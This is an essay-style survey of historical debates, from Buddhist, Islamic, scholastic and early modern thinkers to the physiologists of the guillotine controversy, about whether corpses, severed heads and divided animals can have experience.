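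A monk in cessation was hard to tell from a corpse. In another early discourse, some herdsmen and farmers found a monk named Sanjiva sitting in cessation under a tree. They took him for dead, piled grass, wood and cow dung around him, lit it and left. The next morning he got up and went to the village for alms. They could have felt that he was warm by touching his chest, but they had apparently looked only for breath and movement.

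Buddhists had trouble explaining how the mind starts again after cessation, because they believed that each mental event arises from earlier conditions, and cessation leaves a gap in that chain. Sharf describes several rival solutions. Buddhaghosa, the leading Theravada commentator, said that the monk resolves beforehand to emerge after a set time, typically seven days, but this doesn't explain how a resolution can take effect when there is no mind. Some Sarvastivada thinkers held that past things still exist, so the last thought before the gap can cause the first thought after it. The Sautrantikas held that seeds of mental activity lie dormant in the body, while the Yogacara school placed them in an unmanifest "storehouse consciousness". Vasumitra denied that the gap was complete, holding that some subtle thought continues throughout.

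The Sautrantika theory comes closest to treating the capacity for experience as a condition of the body. It resembles the ordinary modern explanation that people wake from deep anaesthesia with their memories because the brain keeps a structure from which experience can resume. But the seeds could not be enough by themselves, or a fresh corpse that still held them might wake up too, so heat and vitality must make the difference. If Vasumitra was right, however, cessation is a poor example of a living body without experience, because very faint experience might continue unnoticed.

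Buddhists also described gods who have bodies but no minds. These gods had once been meditators who blamed consciousness for all suffering, and they were reborn without it for hundreds of aeons. The Sarvastivadins thought that something real must be holding back the gods' minds, as a dike holds back a river. Vasubandhu, their best-known critic, replied that "mindlessness" is just a name for the absence of thought. He was surely right about this, and the same reasoning applies to corpses, since saying that a corpse has no experience doesn't mean that it contains something extra that prevents experience.

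Buddhists can accept all this and still hold that some experience needs no living body. Their cosmology includes formless beings with minds and no bodies, so Sariputta's rule that the senses depend on vitality excludes seeing and hearing in a corpse but allows subtler states. *The Postmortem Tukdam State, its Tibetan and Scientific Figurations* describes meditators who are clinically dead but whose bodies show none of the normal changes of death for days, and sometimes for weeks. Tibetan Buddhists believe that these people are resting in a subtle state of consciousness and are still in the process of dying. A defender of Democritus could have argued the same way. But slow decay of tissue would be weak evidence of experience even if every case were well documented.

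Sharf suspects that Buddhists devised these states partly to defend their ideal of nirvana, which outsiders took for annihilation. If pure insentience was a different state from nirvana, then people who sought nirvana were not seeking insentience. He also argues that such doctrines helped Buddhists think about sentience and death, much as thought experiments about brains in vats help philosophers now.

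### The traveller with a dead man's body

Sharf (2023), in *The Curious Case of the Conscious Corpse*, calls another Buddhist story a thought experiment. The story comes from a treatise probably written around the beginning of the fourth century, which survives only in the Chinese translation Kumarajiva made about a hundred years later. In *Is This Me?*, Huang and Ganeri translate the story from the Chinese.

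An envoy is spending the night alone in an empty house when a demon comes in with a corpse. A second demon arrives and claims the corpse, and they ask the envoy who carried it in. He expects to die whatever he says, so he tells the truth and names the first demon. The second demon angrily tears off one of the envoy's arms, and the first replaces it with an arm from the corpse. They do the same with his other arm, his feet, his head and his sides, until his whole body has come from the corpse. Then the demons eat the discarded pieces and leave.

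The traveller has watched them eat the body that his mother bore. He can't decide whether he now has a body, since the one he has is entirely someone else's. In the morning he returns to where he came from and asks some monks whether he still has a body. When they ask who he is, he says he doesn't even know whether he is a person. The monks tell him that there was never an "I" in his body, before or after that night, only a combination of elements that he thought of as his. He accepts this and achieves liberation.

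In the treatise, the author uses the story to answer an objection. The opponent says that everyone thinks of an "I" in their own body and never in another's, but that if the "I" were merely a mistake, people should make it about other bodies too. The author replies that they sometimes do, and gives the traveller as an example. In the older version of the story, which Huang and Ganeri trace to legends about the emperor Ashoka, a Buddhist master disguises himself as a demon to cure a pupil of excessive attachment to his own body, and the pupil shows no confusion about who he is.

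The monks' conclusion doesn't follow from what happened to the man. Huang and Ganeri point out that he remembers his mother and the way home, which suggests that he survived in a different body. Sarvastivada thinkers could accept this, because they made a person's identity depend on psychological continuity. The Carvakas are supposed to have made it depend on the body's material, in which case a different man walked home. The gradual change is a difficulty for both views, since losing one arm plainly doesn't end anyone's existence and no later step looks decisive. The replacement of the head is the best candidate, but it isn't discussed in the story, and neither is the brain.

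The story also bears on what a corpse lacks, though its author did not use it for that purpose. The dead man's flesh felt nothing at nightfall, but by morning the same flesh, in the same human arrangement, was the body of a man worrying about his identity. So the corpse cannot have lacked the right matter or visible arrangement, and whatever it did lack reached the dead parts through the living man. A Nyaya philosopher would say that his self had taken them over. A Carvaka could answer that each new limb joined a process that was already running, as fresh dough begins to ferment when a baker mixes it with old. Both explanations fit the story, but the surgery in it was done by demons, so it is not evidence that either would work.

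Because the demons ate the traveller's original parts, the story avoids a further difficulty. If they had reassembled those parts into a man, there would have been two candidates for the traveller, one with his memories and one with his flesh. If the reassembled man had woken up with the same memories, neither the monks nor their rivals could easily have said which man was the traveller.

### Atoms, wholes and the punishment of the grave

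Islamic theologians faced a more practical version of the problem, because tradition taught that the dead are questioned and sometimes punished in their graves, yet an exhumed corpse shows no sign of either. They had to explain what God would need to do to a corpse for it to suffer.

Most medieval Islamic theologians thought that bodies consist of indivisible atoms, and that God creates qualities such as colour, life and knowledge, called "accidents", in those atoms. They disagreed about how much matter a thing needs to live and perceive.

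The Mu'tazilites of Basra, whose leading figures included Abu Hashim (died 933) and Abd al-Jabbar (died 1025), held that life requires a structured body. The accident of life is present in the parts, but only the body as a whole is alive, knows, perceives and acts. Otherwise, they argued, each living part of a man would be a separate knower and agent, and these might want different things. Vatsyayana had the same worry, but he concluded that the subject is not a body at all.

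The Ash'arites took the opposite view. Their founder, al-Ash'ari, had studied with Abu Hashim's father before he broke with the school. They held that an accident can characterise only the atom it is in, so life in one atom can't make its neighbour alive, let alone a whole made of many atoms. In their view, God normally creates life in bodies with a certain structure, but this is only his custom, and he could create life and perception in a single isolated atom.

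Each side had found a weakness in the other's view. The Basrans said that something in the parts gives a new state to the whole, but this describes the effect more than it explains it. The Ash'arites avoided that problem but were left with many subjects in one body. Maimonides, the Jewish philosopher, reports in his *Guide of the Perplexed* that theologians of this kind could not agree whether knowledge is in every atom of the person who knows or in only one. If it is in every atom, one body contains countless knowers. If it is in only one, the rest of the person knows nothing, and he counts as a knower only because he contains that atom.

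The idea that a single atom can be alive made the punishment of the grave easier to defend. Al-Juwayni, an eleventh-century Ash'arite, said that God brings certain parts of the dead person back to life, from the heart or elsewhere, and that the questioning in the grave is addressed to them. His pupil al-Ghazali used the same idea to answer people who objected that the corpse doesn't move. He argued that a sleeper can suffer in a nightmare while his body lies still, so the fact that a bystander sees nothing proves little. If a wild animal has eaten someone, al-Ghazali said, its belly is his grave, and God can restore life to some part that perceives the punishment.

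The Basrans could accept the punishment, but not that so small a victim could suffer it. Mankdim, who expounded Abd al-Jabbar's theology in the eleventh century, insisted that God must first revive the dead, because something inanimate cannot be punished. On Basran principles, reviving the dead means restoring enough structure to make a living whole. The man in the animal's belly is then a much harder case, because God would have to reassemble much of his body before there was a living person to punish.

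On both accounts, the corpse feels nothing until God adds life to it, and whatever then suffers is to that extent no longer dead. They differ over how small a subject of experience can be. Al-Ghazali's comparison with the sleeper is a fair reply to someone who thinks stillness proves insensibility, but it gives no reason to believe that anything is being felt. A living atom hidden in a dead heart would look just like an ordinary one. It is also unclear why the atom should count as the sinner, since the man stole with his whole body, and punishing the atom alone seems unfair.

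### One form or several in the corpse

Latin theologians found the homonymy principle in Aristotle and in the commentaries of Averroes, and disagreed about how far to apply it. Like Aristotle, they thought of a living thing as matter with a form. Its *substantial form* makes it the kind of thing it is, unlike features such as colour, which can change without the thing ceasing to exist. Their dispute was over how many substantial forms a human being has.

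Thomas Aquinas (died 1274) said that a human being has only one substantial form, the rational soul, which makes him a human, an animal, a living thing and a body. When the soul leaves, only matter remains, and it immediately takes on some other form. Strictly speaking, the man's body has then ceased to exist, and the corpse is a new body. Aquinas therefore applied the homonymy principle to every part of the corpse, so that its flesh, like its eye, has only the name in common with the living part.

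For Aquinas, a corpse does not, strictly speaking, keep the living body's face and scars. A scar belongs to the substance that has it, and that substance is gone at death, so the corpse is a new body with a new scar in the same place. This sounds wrong to anyone who has sat beside a deathbed and seen the same face and scars remain. Metaphysicians still dispute whether anything survives death as a corpse, and they still have to explain why the corpse has a scar where the living body had one.

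The question was urgent for Christians because they believed that Christ's body lay dead in the tomb for three days. If a corpse is always a new body, the body in the tomb had never been his. Aquinas answered that it was the same body because it was still united to the same divine person. Other people's bodies have no such union, so he held that their corpses are the same in matter but not the same without qualification. In 1277 Robert Kilwardby, the archbishop of Canterbury, prohibited the teaching at Oxford of several theses connected with the doctrine that a human being has only one substantial form. His successor, John Pecham, condemned the doctrine in 1286.

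John Duns Scotus (died 1308) offered an alternative that better fit what happens at death. He held that an animal has a form of bodiliness as well as a soul. This form makes the matter into an organised body, and the soul makes that body alive. At death the soul goes but the form of bodiliness stays, at least for a time, so the corpse is the same body that was alive. Without the soul it is unstable and gradually decays.

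Scotus argued for the second form on the grounds that a man who drowns, falls on a sword or dies of a fever leaves the same kind of corpse. If the corpse had a new form, whatever killed him should have produced it, and it would be strange for water, iron and disease all to produce the same one. It is simpler to suppose that they destroyed something and left the rest as it was. This argument is strong, but a follower of Aquinas could reply that the result depends on the matter as well as the cause, since wood turns to ash whether a candle or lightning sets fire to it. However, that reply explains why the scar remains on the corpse only if the matter was already arranged in a certain way, and it is then harder to say why this arrangement doesn't count as something that survives.

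On Scotus's theory, a corpse cannot feel, even though its eye is still a real part of the original body. The form of bodiliness makes a body fit to receive a soul, but the power to sense comes with the soul. Aquinas reaches the same conclusion more directly. He thought that seeing is an act of soul and body together, so after death the separated soul has no eye to see with, and the corpse has no soul. Unlike Aquinas, who thought the corpse no longer has organs, Scotus can allow that it has an eye in fairly good order, though nobody sees with it.

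Neither theory specifies when the soul leaves, so either would allow it to linger in a newly severed head. It could not also linger in the trunk, because both men held that the human soul is indivisible.

### The souls of a divided worm

In a dialogue on the soul from the late fourth century, Augustine tells how some students in the Italian countryside found a long, many-footed worm, and one of them cut it in two with his stylus. The halves ran off in opposite directions as fast as if they had been two animals. The students brought the pieces to Augustine, and he and his friend Alypius watched them run about as the cutting continued. Augustine admits he was tempted to conclude that the soul is a divisible body.

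Augustine used a comparison with words to resist the conclusion that cutting a worm in two divides its soul. The Latin word *sol* (sun) loses its meaning when broken into letters, but *Lucifer*, the name of the morning star, divides into two pieces that each still mean something. Meaning has no length, so it isn't divided when the sound is, and perhaps the same is true of the worm's soul. The comparison is ingenious, but it leaves open how many souls there are. The pieces of *Lucifer* have meanings of their own that differ from the meaning of the whole, which suggests that each half of the worm has a soul that the whole worm did not.

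Aquinas followed Aristotle in holding that an animal whose pieces can live after it is cut up has one soul in actuality and several in potentiality, and he added an explanation of why worms differ from horses. A horse's soul needs many different organs, and no piece of a horse has enough of them. A worm's body is much the same along its length, so each piece has what a worm's soul requires. This explains well why the pieces can live, but it makes it harder to explain why the worm was only one perceiver before it was cut, because a segment that is more complete in itself seems to need the others less in order to feel.

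John Buridan, who taught at Paris in the fourteenth century, treated the souls of animals as extended through their bodies and alike in every part. On this view, the soul in a horse's foot could see if the foot had an eye. Cutting a worm divides its soul much as pouring divides water between two jugs, so the second soul needs no separate origin. But each half of the water was already water before it was poured, and by the same reasoning the front half of an uncut worm should already be something that feels. A defender might reserve the word "animal" for a whole that is not part of a larger animal. The uncut worm would then count as one animal, but the question of how many things in it feel would remain open.

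## Indivisible minds and divisible animals, 1640 to 1790

If an animal's soul extends through its body, as Buridan thought, a knife can divide the soul. René Descartes avoided this difficulty in the human case by denying that the mind extends through anything. In *Meditation VI* (1641), he argued that a body is by nature always divisible, while the mind is "utterly indivisible". When he considered himself only as a thing that thinks, he could find no parts. Willing, understanding and sensing were not parts of him, since one and the same mind did all three. His synopsis of the *Meditations* adds that we can't conceive of half a mind, though we can conceive of half of any body, however small.

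Descartes used the argument mainly to show that the mind is not a body, but he also applied it to amputation. He said that the mind loses nothing when a surgeon removes a foot. Because the mind has no parts, the severed foot can't contain one.

Descartes's argument is weakest where it moves from finding no parts in the mind to concluding that it has none. Introspection may miss the mind's parts, as a distant observer misses the bricks in a wall. A stroke can destroy someone's speech and leave her sight intact, which looks rather like the loss of a part. Descartes could reply that the mind is still whole and has lost the use of a bodily instrument, but then the evidence fits both views.

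### Pain in a missing limb

Descartes also drew on reports from people who had lost an arm or a leg and sometimes still seemed to feel pain in the missing limb. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he describes a girl with a diseased hand, whose surgeon covered her eyes whenever he treated her. When gangrene set in, he amputated the arm at the elbow and put bandages in its place so that she would not know. She went on complaining of pain, first in one finger of the missing hand and then in another.

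He explained such cases by comparing a nerve to a cord running from the limb to the brain. A pull anywhere along the cord moves the far end in the same way. A disturbance in the stump can therefore cause the same motion in the brain that an injured finger used to cause, and the mind feels pain as if in the finger. He concluded that even in a healthy person, the mind feels pain in the hand only because of what happens in the brain.

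Nerves don't work like cords, and phantom pain seems to come from changes in the spinal cord and brain as well as from the stump. But the main inference is sound, because the girl's pain can't have been in fingers she no longer had.

The case shows that the girl could feel the pain without her hand, but it leaves open whether the amputated hand could feel pain by itself. Descartes ruled that out on other grounds, since he thought that only a mind can feel and that the mind is joined to the body through the brain.

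On the usual reading, Descartes also held that animals are machines without minds. Augustine's worm was then no puzzle, because its halves were two machines that had not yet run down. But few people could believe this view of animals for long. *The use of scripture in the beast machine controversy* cites the Abbé Macy, who thought animals were machines but admitted in 1737 that all philosophers, or at least most of them, gave animals souls.

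### Whether many things can think one thought

Later philosophers had a better argument that the mind is indivisible, which did not depend on looking inward and failing to see parts. Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of it in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in order to criticise it. He called it the Achilles, meaning the strongest, of all such arguments about the soul. The argument is as follows.

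1. Suppose that something composite thinks.
2. Whatever a composite thing does is the sum of what its parts do, as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts.
3. So each part would have a part of the thought, and only the parts taken together would have all of it.
4. But when parts of a thought are distributed among different beings, they never make up a whole thought.
5. So nothing composite can think, and whatever thinks is simple.

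Kant illustrates the fourth step with a line of verse. If six people each think of one word, nobody has thought of the whole line. The Basran theologians and Vatsyayana had worried that a body with feeling parts would contain many subjects. This argument goes further, because it implies that those subjects would not add up to the original single subject. It also implies that no brain thinks, whether in a living person or a severed head, since a brain is composite.

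Kant objected that nobody can establish the fourth step. A thought consists of many representations, he said, so its unity is collective. As far as the concepts go, that unity could belong to many substances acting together just as well as to a single simple one. Experience can't prove the step either, because it never shows that something must be so.

He also explained why the argument seems compelling. To imagine another thinking being, we have to put ourselves in its place, so we think of it as an "I". We can't divide this "I" among several thinkers. But that is a fact about how we represent a thinker, and a simple representation can stand for a complicated thing, as a dot on a map can stand for London.

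Kant's objection is good, but a materialist would want more. He shows that the argument fails to exclude a composite thinker, without explaining how one is possible. The six people with their six words therefore remain a difficulty. The parts of a brain must have some relation to one another that the six people lack, and theorists of composite subjects still disagree about what it is.

Kant also compared the transfer of consciousness to a collision between elastic balls, in which one ball can pass its whole motion to another. If one thinking substance passed all its states, and its consciousness of them, to a second, and the second passed them to a third, the last would remember everything as its own past, but it would not be the substance that had lived through it. So if a severed head woke up with all the prisoner's memories and was certain that it was the prisoner, its certainty would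 not prove that it was.

### Leibniz's animals within animals

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz agreed with Descartes that a true subject is indivisible, but thought it absurd to limit such subjects to human beings. In his *Correspondence with Arnauld*, written in the 1680s, he held that every living body contains countless smaller living things, each with a soul or something like one. Microscopes had recently shown that a drop of water could be full of tiny creatures, and he took this as support. He did not think that all these souls felt pleasure or pain. He also did not think that the soul of the whole was made up of the souls of the parts, so the Achilles argument did not threaten his view.

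Such a crowd makes up one animal because one member of it is dominant. In the *Monadology* (1714), a summary of his philosophy, Leibniz says that each living body has a dominant substance, which in an animal is its soul, and that the body's limbs are full of other living things, each with its own dominant substance. Interpreters usually take dominance to mean that this substance represents what happens in the whole body more distinctly than the others do. It can't mean that the dominant substance acts on the others, because Leibniz denied that substances act on one another.

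According to Leibniz, death ends this arrangement but does not destroy any perceiver. The animal shrinks, its soul keeps some minute living body, and its perceptions become very limited. The *Monadology* compares this condition to a faint or a dreamless sleep, in which there are many small perceptions but none stands out. Leibniz makes an exception for human souls, which keep their memory and moral character because they are citizens of God's republic.

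A dead dog therefore contains as many perceiving things as a live one, but they no longer make up a dog. The corpse as a whole perceives nothing, because it is an aggregate, like a pile of stones. The dog's own soul may be in some speck of the corpse or may have gone elsewhere. Leibniz used "perception" for any state in which a substance represents other things, including states of which it is unaware. Most of what goes on in a corpse would be of that unaware kind, so his view does not imply that corpses are full of feeling. *Corporeal Substances and True Unities* (Baxter 1995) describes a disagreement among interpreters over whether a Leibnizian animal is just its soul or a composite that includes a body. On the first reading, the dog was never the thing that now lies on the floor, while on the second it was, but has since contracted to something too small to see.

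In a letter in the *Correspondence*, the theologian Antoine Arnauld questioned Leibniz about cases where indivisible souls look least plausible. He asked what we should say about a worm whose two halves both move as before, and what would become of a hundred thousand indestructible souls if a house full of silkworms burned down. Leibniz answered that the worm's soul stays in one half, and that the other half need not be animated even if it moves. If someone keeps destroying the insect, he argued, its soul survives in a part small enough to escape him. As for the silkworms, Leibniz saw no reason why ashes should not contain living bodies.

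No observation could refute Leibniz's theory, which counts against it. We couldn't tell from the behaviour of a cut worm's two halves which one had the soul. But the theory does address a problem Aristotle left open, how a cut can turn one perceiver into two. If both halves perceive, Leibniz can say that the second perceiver was there all along and has merely stopped being subordinate. In return, he has to accept that a man's foot may contain perceivers whose states the man knows nothing about, an idea Vatsyayana had thought absurd.

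Arnauld also noticed that a cutting from a tree grows into another tree. In *The Correspondence between Leibniz and Arnauld*, he infers that on Leibniz's principles plants can't have an indivisible form, so only animals would have one. This distinction between plants and animals was reasonable as long as nobody knew of an animal that grows from cuttings.

### Trembley's polyp

In the summer of 1740 Abraham Trembley, a Genevan tutor working near The Hague, found some small green and brown tubes with arms in a pond. They looked like plants but moved, so he cut one in two to find out whether they were plants or animals. He expected to conclude that it was a plant if both halves grew. Both did, but the creature (now called *Hydra*) also walked about, caught worms and swallowed them.

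Trembley next cut polyps into pieces, as he describes in *Observations and Experiments upon the Freshwater Polypus*, a report for the Royal Society in London. When he cut one across the body, the front half crept and ate on the same day. The back half had no head, but in summer it began to sprout arms within 24 hours and had a complete new head in a few days. Polyps cut into three or four pieces regrew just as well as those cut in two. By letting the pieces grow and cutting them again, he made 50 polyps out of one. He stopped there only because the process had no natural end.

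Lengthwise cuts healed even faster. He split one polyp between seven and eight in the morning, and by mid-afternoon each half could eat a worm as long as itself. He produced a polyp with seven heads and one tail by splitting only the front end and then splitting the new heads. When he cut off all seven heads, the animal grew seven more, and each severed head became a polyp.

Trembley also tried to join polyps by placing the front half of one against the back half of another, and sometimes the halves grew together. One of these composites ate the next day, was still well two months later, and had produced young from both halves. The biographical article *Trembley, Abraham* describes another operation, in which he pushed one polyp tail first into the mouth of another and the two grew together.

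People who had not seen this tended not to believe it, so Trembley posted live polyps to anyone who wanted to check. Ratcliff (2004), in *Abraham Trembley's Strategy of Generosity and the Scope of Celebrity*, recounts that the first fifty died on the way to Paris because sealing wax had shut out the air. A later batch survived, and in March 1741 the naturalist René-Antoine Ferchault de Réaumur repeated the experiments before the Academy of Sciences. In London, more than 150 people saw the polyps in a single week of March 1743.

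Réaumur saw the problem at once. In his preface of 1742, quoted in Vuillemin's *Hydres de Lerne et arbres animés* (2010), he says that ordinary people can't bring themselves to deny animals a soul and that few philosophers feel entitled to treat them as mere machines. He then asks whether some souls can be cut, and what sort of souls could be chopped up like bodies and grow back. He declined to answer because, he said, discoveries about bodies can't enlighten us about things that are not bodies. Charles Bonnet, who had found worms that regenerate in the same way, raised the same question in print but dropped it within a few lines, and Trembley published nothing about the soul.

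The question had already arisen with Aristotle's insects, but their halves died, so one could say with Leibniz that only one half was really alive as an animal while the other twitched. This reply doesn't work for the polyp, because both halves eat, grow and have young. A defender of indivisible souls could say that the polyp's body is full of germs, each with its own soul, and that a cut allows one of them to develop. Bonnet thought the polyp proved that such germs exist. But germs can't explain the grafts, in which the front of one polyp joins the back of another and two animals seem to become one. If each had an indivisible soul, either one soul has gone or the new animal has two.

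One could avoid all this by denying that polyps feel anything. That now seems quite plausible, since a polyp has a loose net of nerve cells and no brain. If polyps feel nothing, the experiments show that life and growth don't depend on anything indivisible, but they don't show whether experience does. In the 1740s, however, most people inferred that an animal had a soul from the way it moved and fed, and by that test the polyp had one.

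Ratcliff argues that historians have exaggerated the polyp's importance as a source of materialism. Even the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a notorious materialist, concluded from it only that one should be wary of general rules.

### Diderot's swarm

Denis Diderot wrote the article on polyps for the *Encyclopédie* without mentioning the soul. He was bolder in *D'Alembert's Dream*, a dialogue of 1769 that he kept out of print. In it, the mathematician d'Alembert talks in his sleep about a swarm of bees hanging from a branch. If one bee pinches its neighbour, the disturbance spreads through the cluster, and someone who had never seen bees might take it for a single animal with hundreds of heads. If someone softened the legs by which the bees hold on to each other until they fused, the dreamer says, the swarm would become one animal, because its parts would be continuous and no longer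 merely in contact.

The doctor in the dialogue says that our organs are likewise distinct animals, which continuity keeps in general sympathy. He also uses the bees to explain Trembley's results. If they were so small that scissors always passed between them, one could cut the swarm as often as one liked without killing a bee, and it would behave just like a polyp.

This picture is very close to Leibniz's, except that Diderot needs no dominant bee, so he must explain how hundreds of small sensibilities become one. Continuity seems insufficient to explain this. Two people who fused at the hand would presumably still be two people, and the six thinkers of the verse would not get any closer to thinking the whole line by holding hands. Later in the dialogue, Diderot more promisingly compares the brain to a spider at the centre of a web whose threads reach every part of the body. On that model,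 the animal is one subject because everything arrives in one place, but then the fused swarm, which has no such centre, should not be one subject.

The dreamer also says that he acts and reacts as a mass while he is alive, and as molecules once he is dead. Since Diderot was willing to suppose that all matter has at least a dormant sensibility, the molecules of a corpse keep theirs, but none of them is d'Alembert or has anything like his thoughts.

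### Haller, Whytt and the severed finger

Physiologists meanwhile studied a more tractable version of the question: how to tell a part that feels from a part that only moves. Albrecht von Haller, a Swiss professor at Göttingen, reported a large series of experiments on this in 1752. In *De partibus corporis humani sensibilibus et irritabilibus*, he called a part *irritable* if it shortens when touched, and *sensible* if touching it makes an impression on the soul. Since he was less sure that animals have souls, he called their parts sensible if irritating them produced obvious signs of pain or distress.

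Haller used 190 animals in about a year, and admitted that he found the cruelty repugnant. He exposed a part of the living animal, waited for the animal to stop struggling, and then blew on the part, heated it, cut it or applied a corrosive chemical. If the animal cried out, struggled or pulled away, he counted the part as sensible. To test whether irritability depended on the nerves, he tied or cut the nerve to a muscle. The animal no longer reacted to injuries to that muscle, but the muscle still contracted when he pricked it. Hearts and pieces of gut kept moving after he removed them from the body. He concluded that sensibility belongs to the nerves and irritability to the muscle fibres themselves.

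Robert Whytt, a professor of medicine in Edinburgh, replied to Haller in *Physiological essays* (1755), and the two were still arguing in the 1760s. Whytt objected, among other things, that an animal with its leg cut open is already in great pain, which may mask a smaller pain. His concern was justified, because Haller had classed the membranes around the bones and the brain as insensible, and both can hurt badly.

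Their deeper disagreement was about what makes a muscle contract. Whytt thought that no mechanism could explain why a muscle responds to a stimulus, so something in the muscle must feel it. He called this the sentient principle and identified it with the soul. Muscles also respond to stimuli in dead animals and after a surgeon has cut them out, so on his view the soul must still be in them. Huxley quotes him at length on this in *Has a Frog a Soul, and of What Nature Is That Soul* (1870). Whytt held that the soul remains with the body for some time after the heart stops, and that a stimulus can bring it back into action. He saw no reason why it should not also remain in muscles separated from the body.

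Whytt knew that this seemed to divide the soul. He argued that the soul must already act in several places at once in the brain and spinal cord, and that if it can do so without having parts, a gap between those places should make no difference. He compared the soul to God, who is present everywhere and is still one. So the soul might "still act in the separated parts, and yet be only one mind". Whytt kept Descartes' indivisible mind but gave up the idea that a mind has to stay with one connected body. Huxley later drew on this position for a dilemma about headless frogs.

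Haller's best reply was that if someone cut off his finger, he would no longer feel anything that happened to it, and his will and soul would be as complete as before, yet the finger would still be irritable. He concluded that its irritability couldn't be due to his soul, because if his soul were in the finger, he would notice what happened to it.

Whytt could answer that much of what the soul does is unconscious, since nobody is aware of governing his own heartbeat. He could then still claim that there is only one mind in the man and his finger. But if the man can't feel what the finger feels, their states don't belong to one overall experience, and it is unclear what calling them one mind adds. And if the finger's "feeling" isn't conscious at all, it isn't an experience, and Whytt has only renamed what Haller called irritability.

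Haller's argument also has a gap, because it does not rule out that the severed finger contains a subject of its own. His failure to notice anything shows that he is not the subject of whatever goes on in the finger, and he adds that the finger is equally cut off from everyone else's soul. The other half of his work makes a separate subject unlikely, because if muscle fibre contracts by itself, as he found, the finger's twitching is no reason to look for a subject in it.

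Materialists could use these results as easily as Haller, who was devout. *Irritability and Sensibility* describes how La Mettrie and Diderot used both properties to build a theory of living matter that did not require a soul. In 1795 physicians also applied Haller's distinction to victims of the guillotine, but it was harder to apply to a severed head than to a severed finger, because the head still contains the brain, through which, on Haller's account, impressions reach the soul.

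## The severed head, 1795 to today

In 1789 Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, a physician and member of France's revolutionary assembly, proposed that all condemned criminals be beheaded by a machine. Until then France had beheaded nobles and hanged commoners. Guillotin promised that the machine would cause no suffering. In April 1792 doctors watched it being tested on live sheep and three human corpses, and executioners soon began using it. Murat, in *Man Who Thought He Was Napoleon*, gives an estimate of 2,600 to 3,000 deaths by guillotine in Paris alone between March 1793 and August 1794.

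Haller's remarks about a severed finger had interested mainly physiologists. The guillotine made the question public, because the state had promised a painless death and thousands of families wanted to know whether their relatives had suffered. Many people had heard the story of Charlotte Corday, who went to the guillotine in July 1793 for murdering the politician Jean-Paul Marat. A man slapped her severed head in front of the crowd, and her cheeks supposedly reddened with indignation.

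### Soemmerring's case for a feeling head

In the autumn of 1795, after press censorship had ended, the newspaper *Le Moniteur* published a letter from the German anatomist Samuel Thomas von Soemmerring to Konrad Engelbert Oelsner, a Prussian journalist living in France. Oelsner supported Soemmerring's argument in print.

1. The brain is the organ of feeling and of the self. Amputees who feel pain in a missing limb show that even bodily pain doesn't need the part that seems to hurt.
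2. The guillotine leaves the brain whole.
3. The brain keeps some of its vital force after the cut. Luigi Galvani had shown that electricity can make a dead animal's muscles contract, and witnesses had seen severed heads grind their teeth.
4. So feeling and the self persist in the head for a time.

Soemmerring was convinced that severed heads would speak if they still had air and a voice. He thought hanging was kinder because it led to death through sleep. *The Most Gentle of Lethal Methods* (Turner, 2023), a medical review of the controversy, reports that Soemmerring eventually estimated that experience could last up to 15 minutes in a severed head, because the head stays warm for about that long.

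The first two steps hold up well, but the third is weak, because an amputated leg also stays warm for a while and nobody takes that as a sign of feeling. The movements are not much better as evidence. Heinrich von Leveling, a follower of Soemmerring, produced grimaces in guillotined heads by irritating the exposed spinal cord, so a grimace is a poor sign of pain.

Other German doctors saw that the third step depended on blood. Morris, in *The guillotine*, quotes a 1799 medical journal's summary of their dispute. A professor named Wedekind argued that the vessels of the head empty at once, which makes the brain inactive. Clossius, of Tübingen, answered that they don't empty so quickly, and that the brain might keep some activity without circulation. Clossius was right on the second point, though he could not measure how long the activity lasts.

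Jean-Joseph Sue, a military surgeon, agreed with Soemmerring about the head but thought that the trunk suffered too. He pointed to chickens and butterflies that go on moving without their heads, and held that even a moment of awareness after beheading would seem immeasurably long to the victim. He also compared beheading with amputation, and with dislocation of the spine, which leaves feeling in the upper body but not in the lower. The journal called this analogy too absurd to need refuting. It fails because an amputee's pain, like that of Descartes' girl, is no evidence that the severed limb feels anything, and a patient with a broken spine reports no feeling in his legs. Sue's only reason to think that the legs feel something by themselves was that they move.

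### Cabanis and the self that needs the whole body

Pierre-Jean-Georges Cabanis, a physician and philosopher, wrote the best-known reply, partly to comfort the families of the dead. He opposed the death penalty and called the guillotine an instrument of tyranny, but denied that its victims suffered. Chazaud (1998) points out in *Cabanis devant la guillotine* that Cabanis had attended tests of the machine in 1792 and did not mention it.

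Cabanis began by separating movement from awareness, much as Haller had, and like him cited experiments with tied nerves. He also knew of patients who had violent convulsions while unconscious and remembered nothing afterwards. People with damaged spinal cords feel nothing below the injury, yet the parts below it can still move, sometimes in ways that look like the ordinary habits of life. So a twitching face shows only what he called "the remnants of a vitality" in nerves and muscles. As for Corday's blush, he had questioned a doctor he trusted and other witnesses, and he dismissed it as a popular fable. (Turner adds the obvious difficulty that a head with no heart attached can hardly blush.)

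He then proposed that every fibre of the body has a life of its own, and that the self is the combined result of all these lives working in harmony. A fibre may have some sensibility of its own, but this can reach the self only while the fibre is part of the body's nervous harmony. In his view, beheading ends that harmony and so destroys the self at once, although the fibres take longer to die.

The two men therefore disagreed about what makes many impressions belong to one subject. Soemmerring thought that the impressions come together in one place. In a 1796 book, which ended with a critical letter from Kant, he located this place in the fluid that fills the brain's cavities. Cabanis thought that the impressions belong together because the body's parts act together. Diderot had tried both ideas, comparing an animal first to a swarm of bees and then to a spider at the centre of its web.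 If the spider is the right comparison, a beheaded man is still there, though cut off from everything he was connected to, whereas the swarm comparison implies that he has lost most of himself.

People paralysed from the neck down are hard to reconcile with Cabanis's view that the self is the joint result of all the body's fibres. Their brains receive almost nothing from the trunk and limbs through the spinal cord, and send almost nothing back. If Cabanis were right, this injury should destroy the self or leave very little of it, but these people can still talk and remember their childhoods. Cabanis himself relied on patients with damaged cords to show that the parts below the injury feel nothing, but the same patients show that the self can persist without those parts.

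Cabanis could answer that her body is still one living system. Blood carries substances from her organs to her brain, and the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord, still carries signals from those organs. A severed head has neither connection. This reply makes his view consistent with her case, but it gives up the claim that every fibre contributes to the self. He would need to say which connections matter, and to show that the blood and the vagus help to make up the self rather than just keeping the brain alive and supplied with signals.

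Head transplants bear on this second point. Turner describes a 1970 operation in which a surgeon named White exchanged the heads of monkeys, cutting through the spine in the neck. Afterwards, two of the heads showed a normal waking EEG. If these monkeys were awake, a head can be conscious without its original body, as long as another body supplies it with blood. A body so easily replaced looks more like life support than part of a self, though Cabanis might say that each head had joined a new harmony with its new body.

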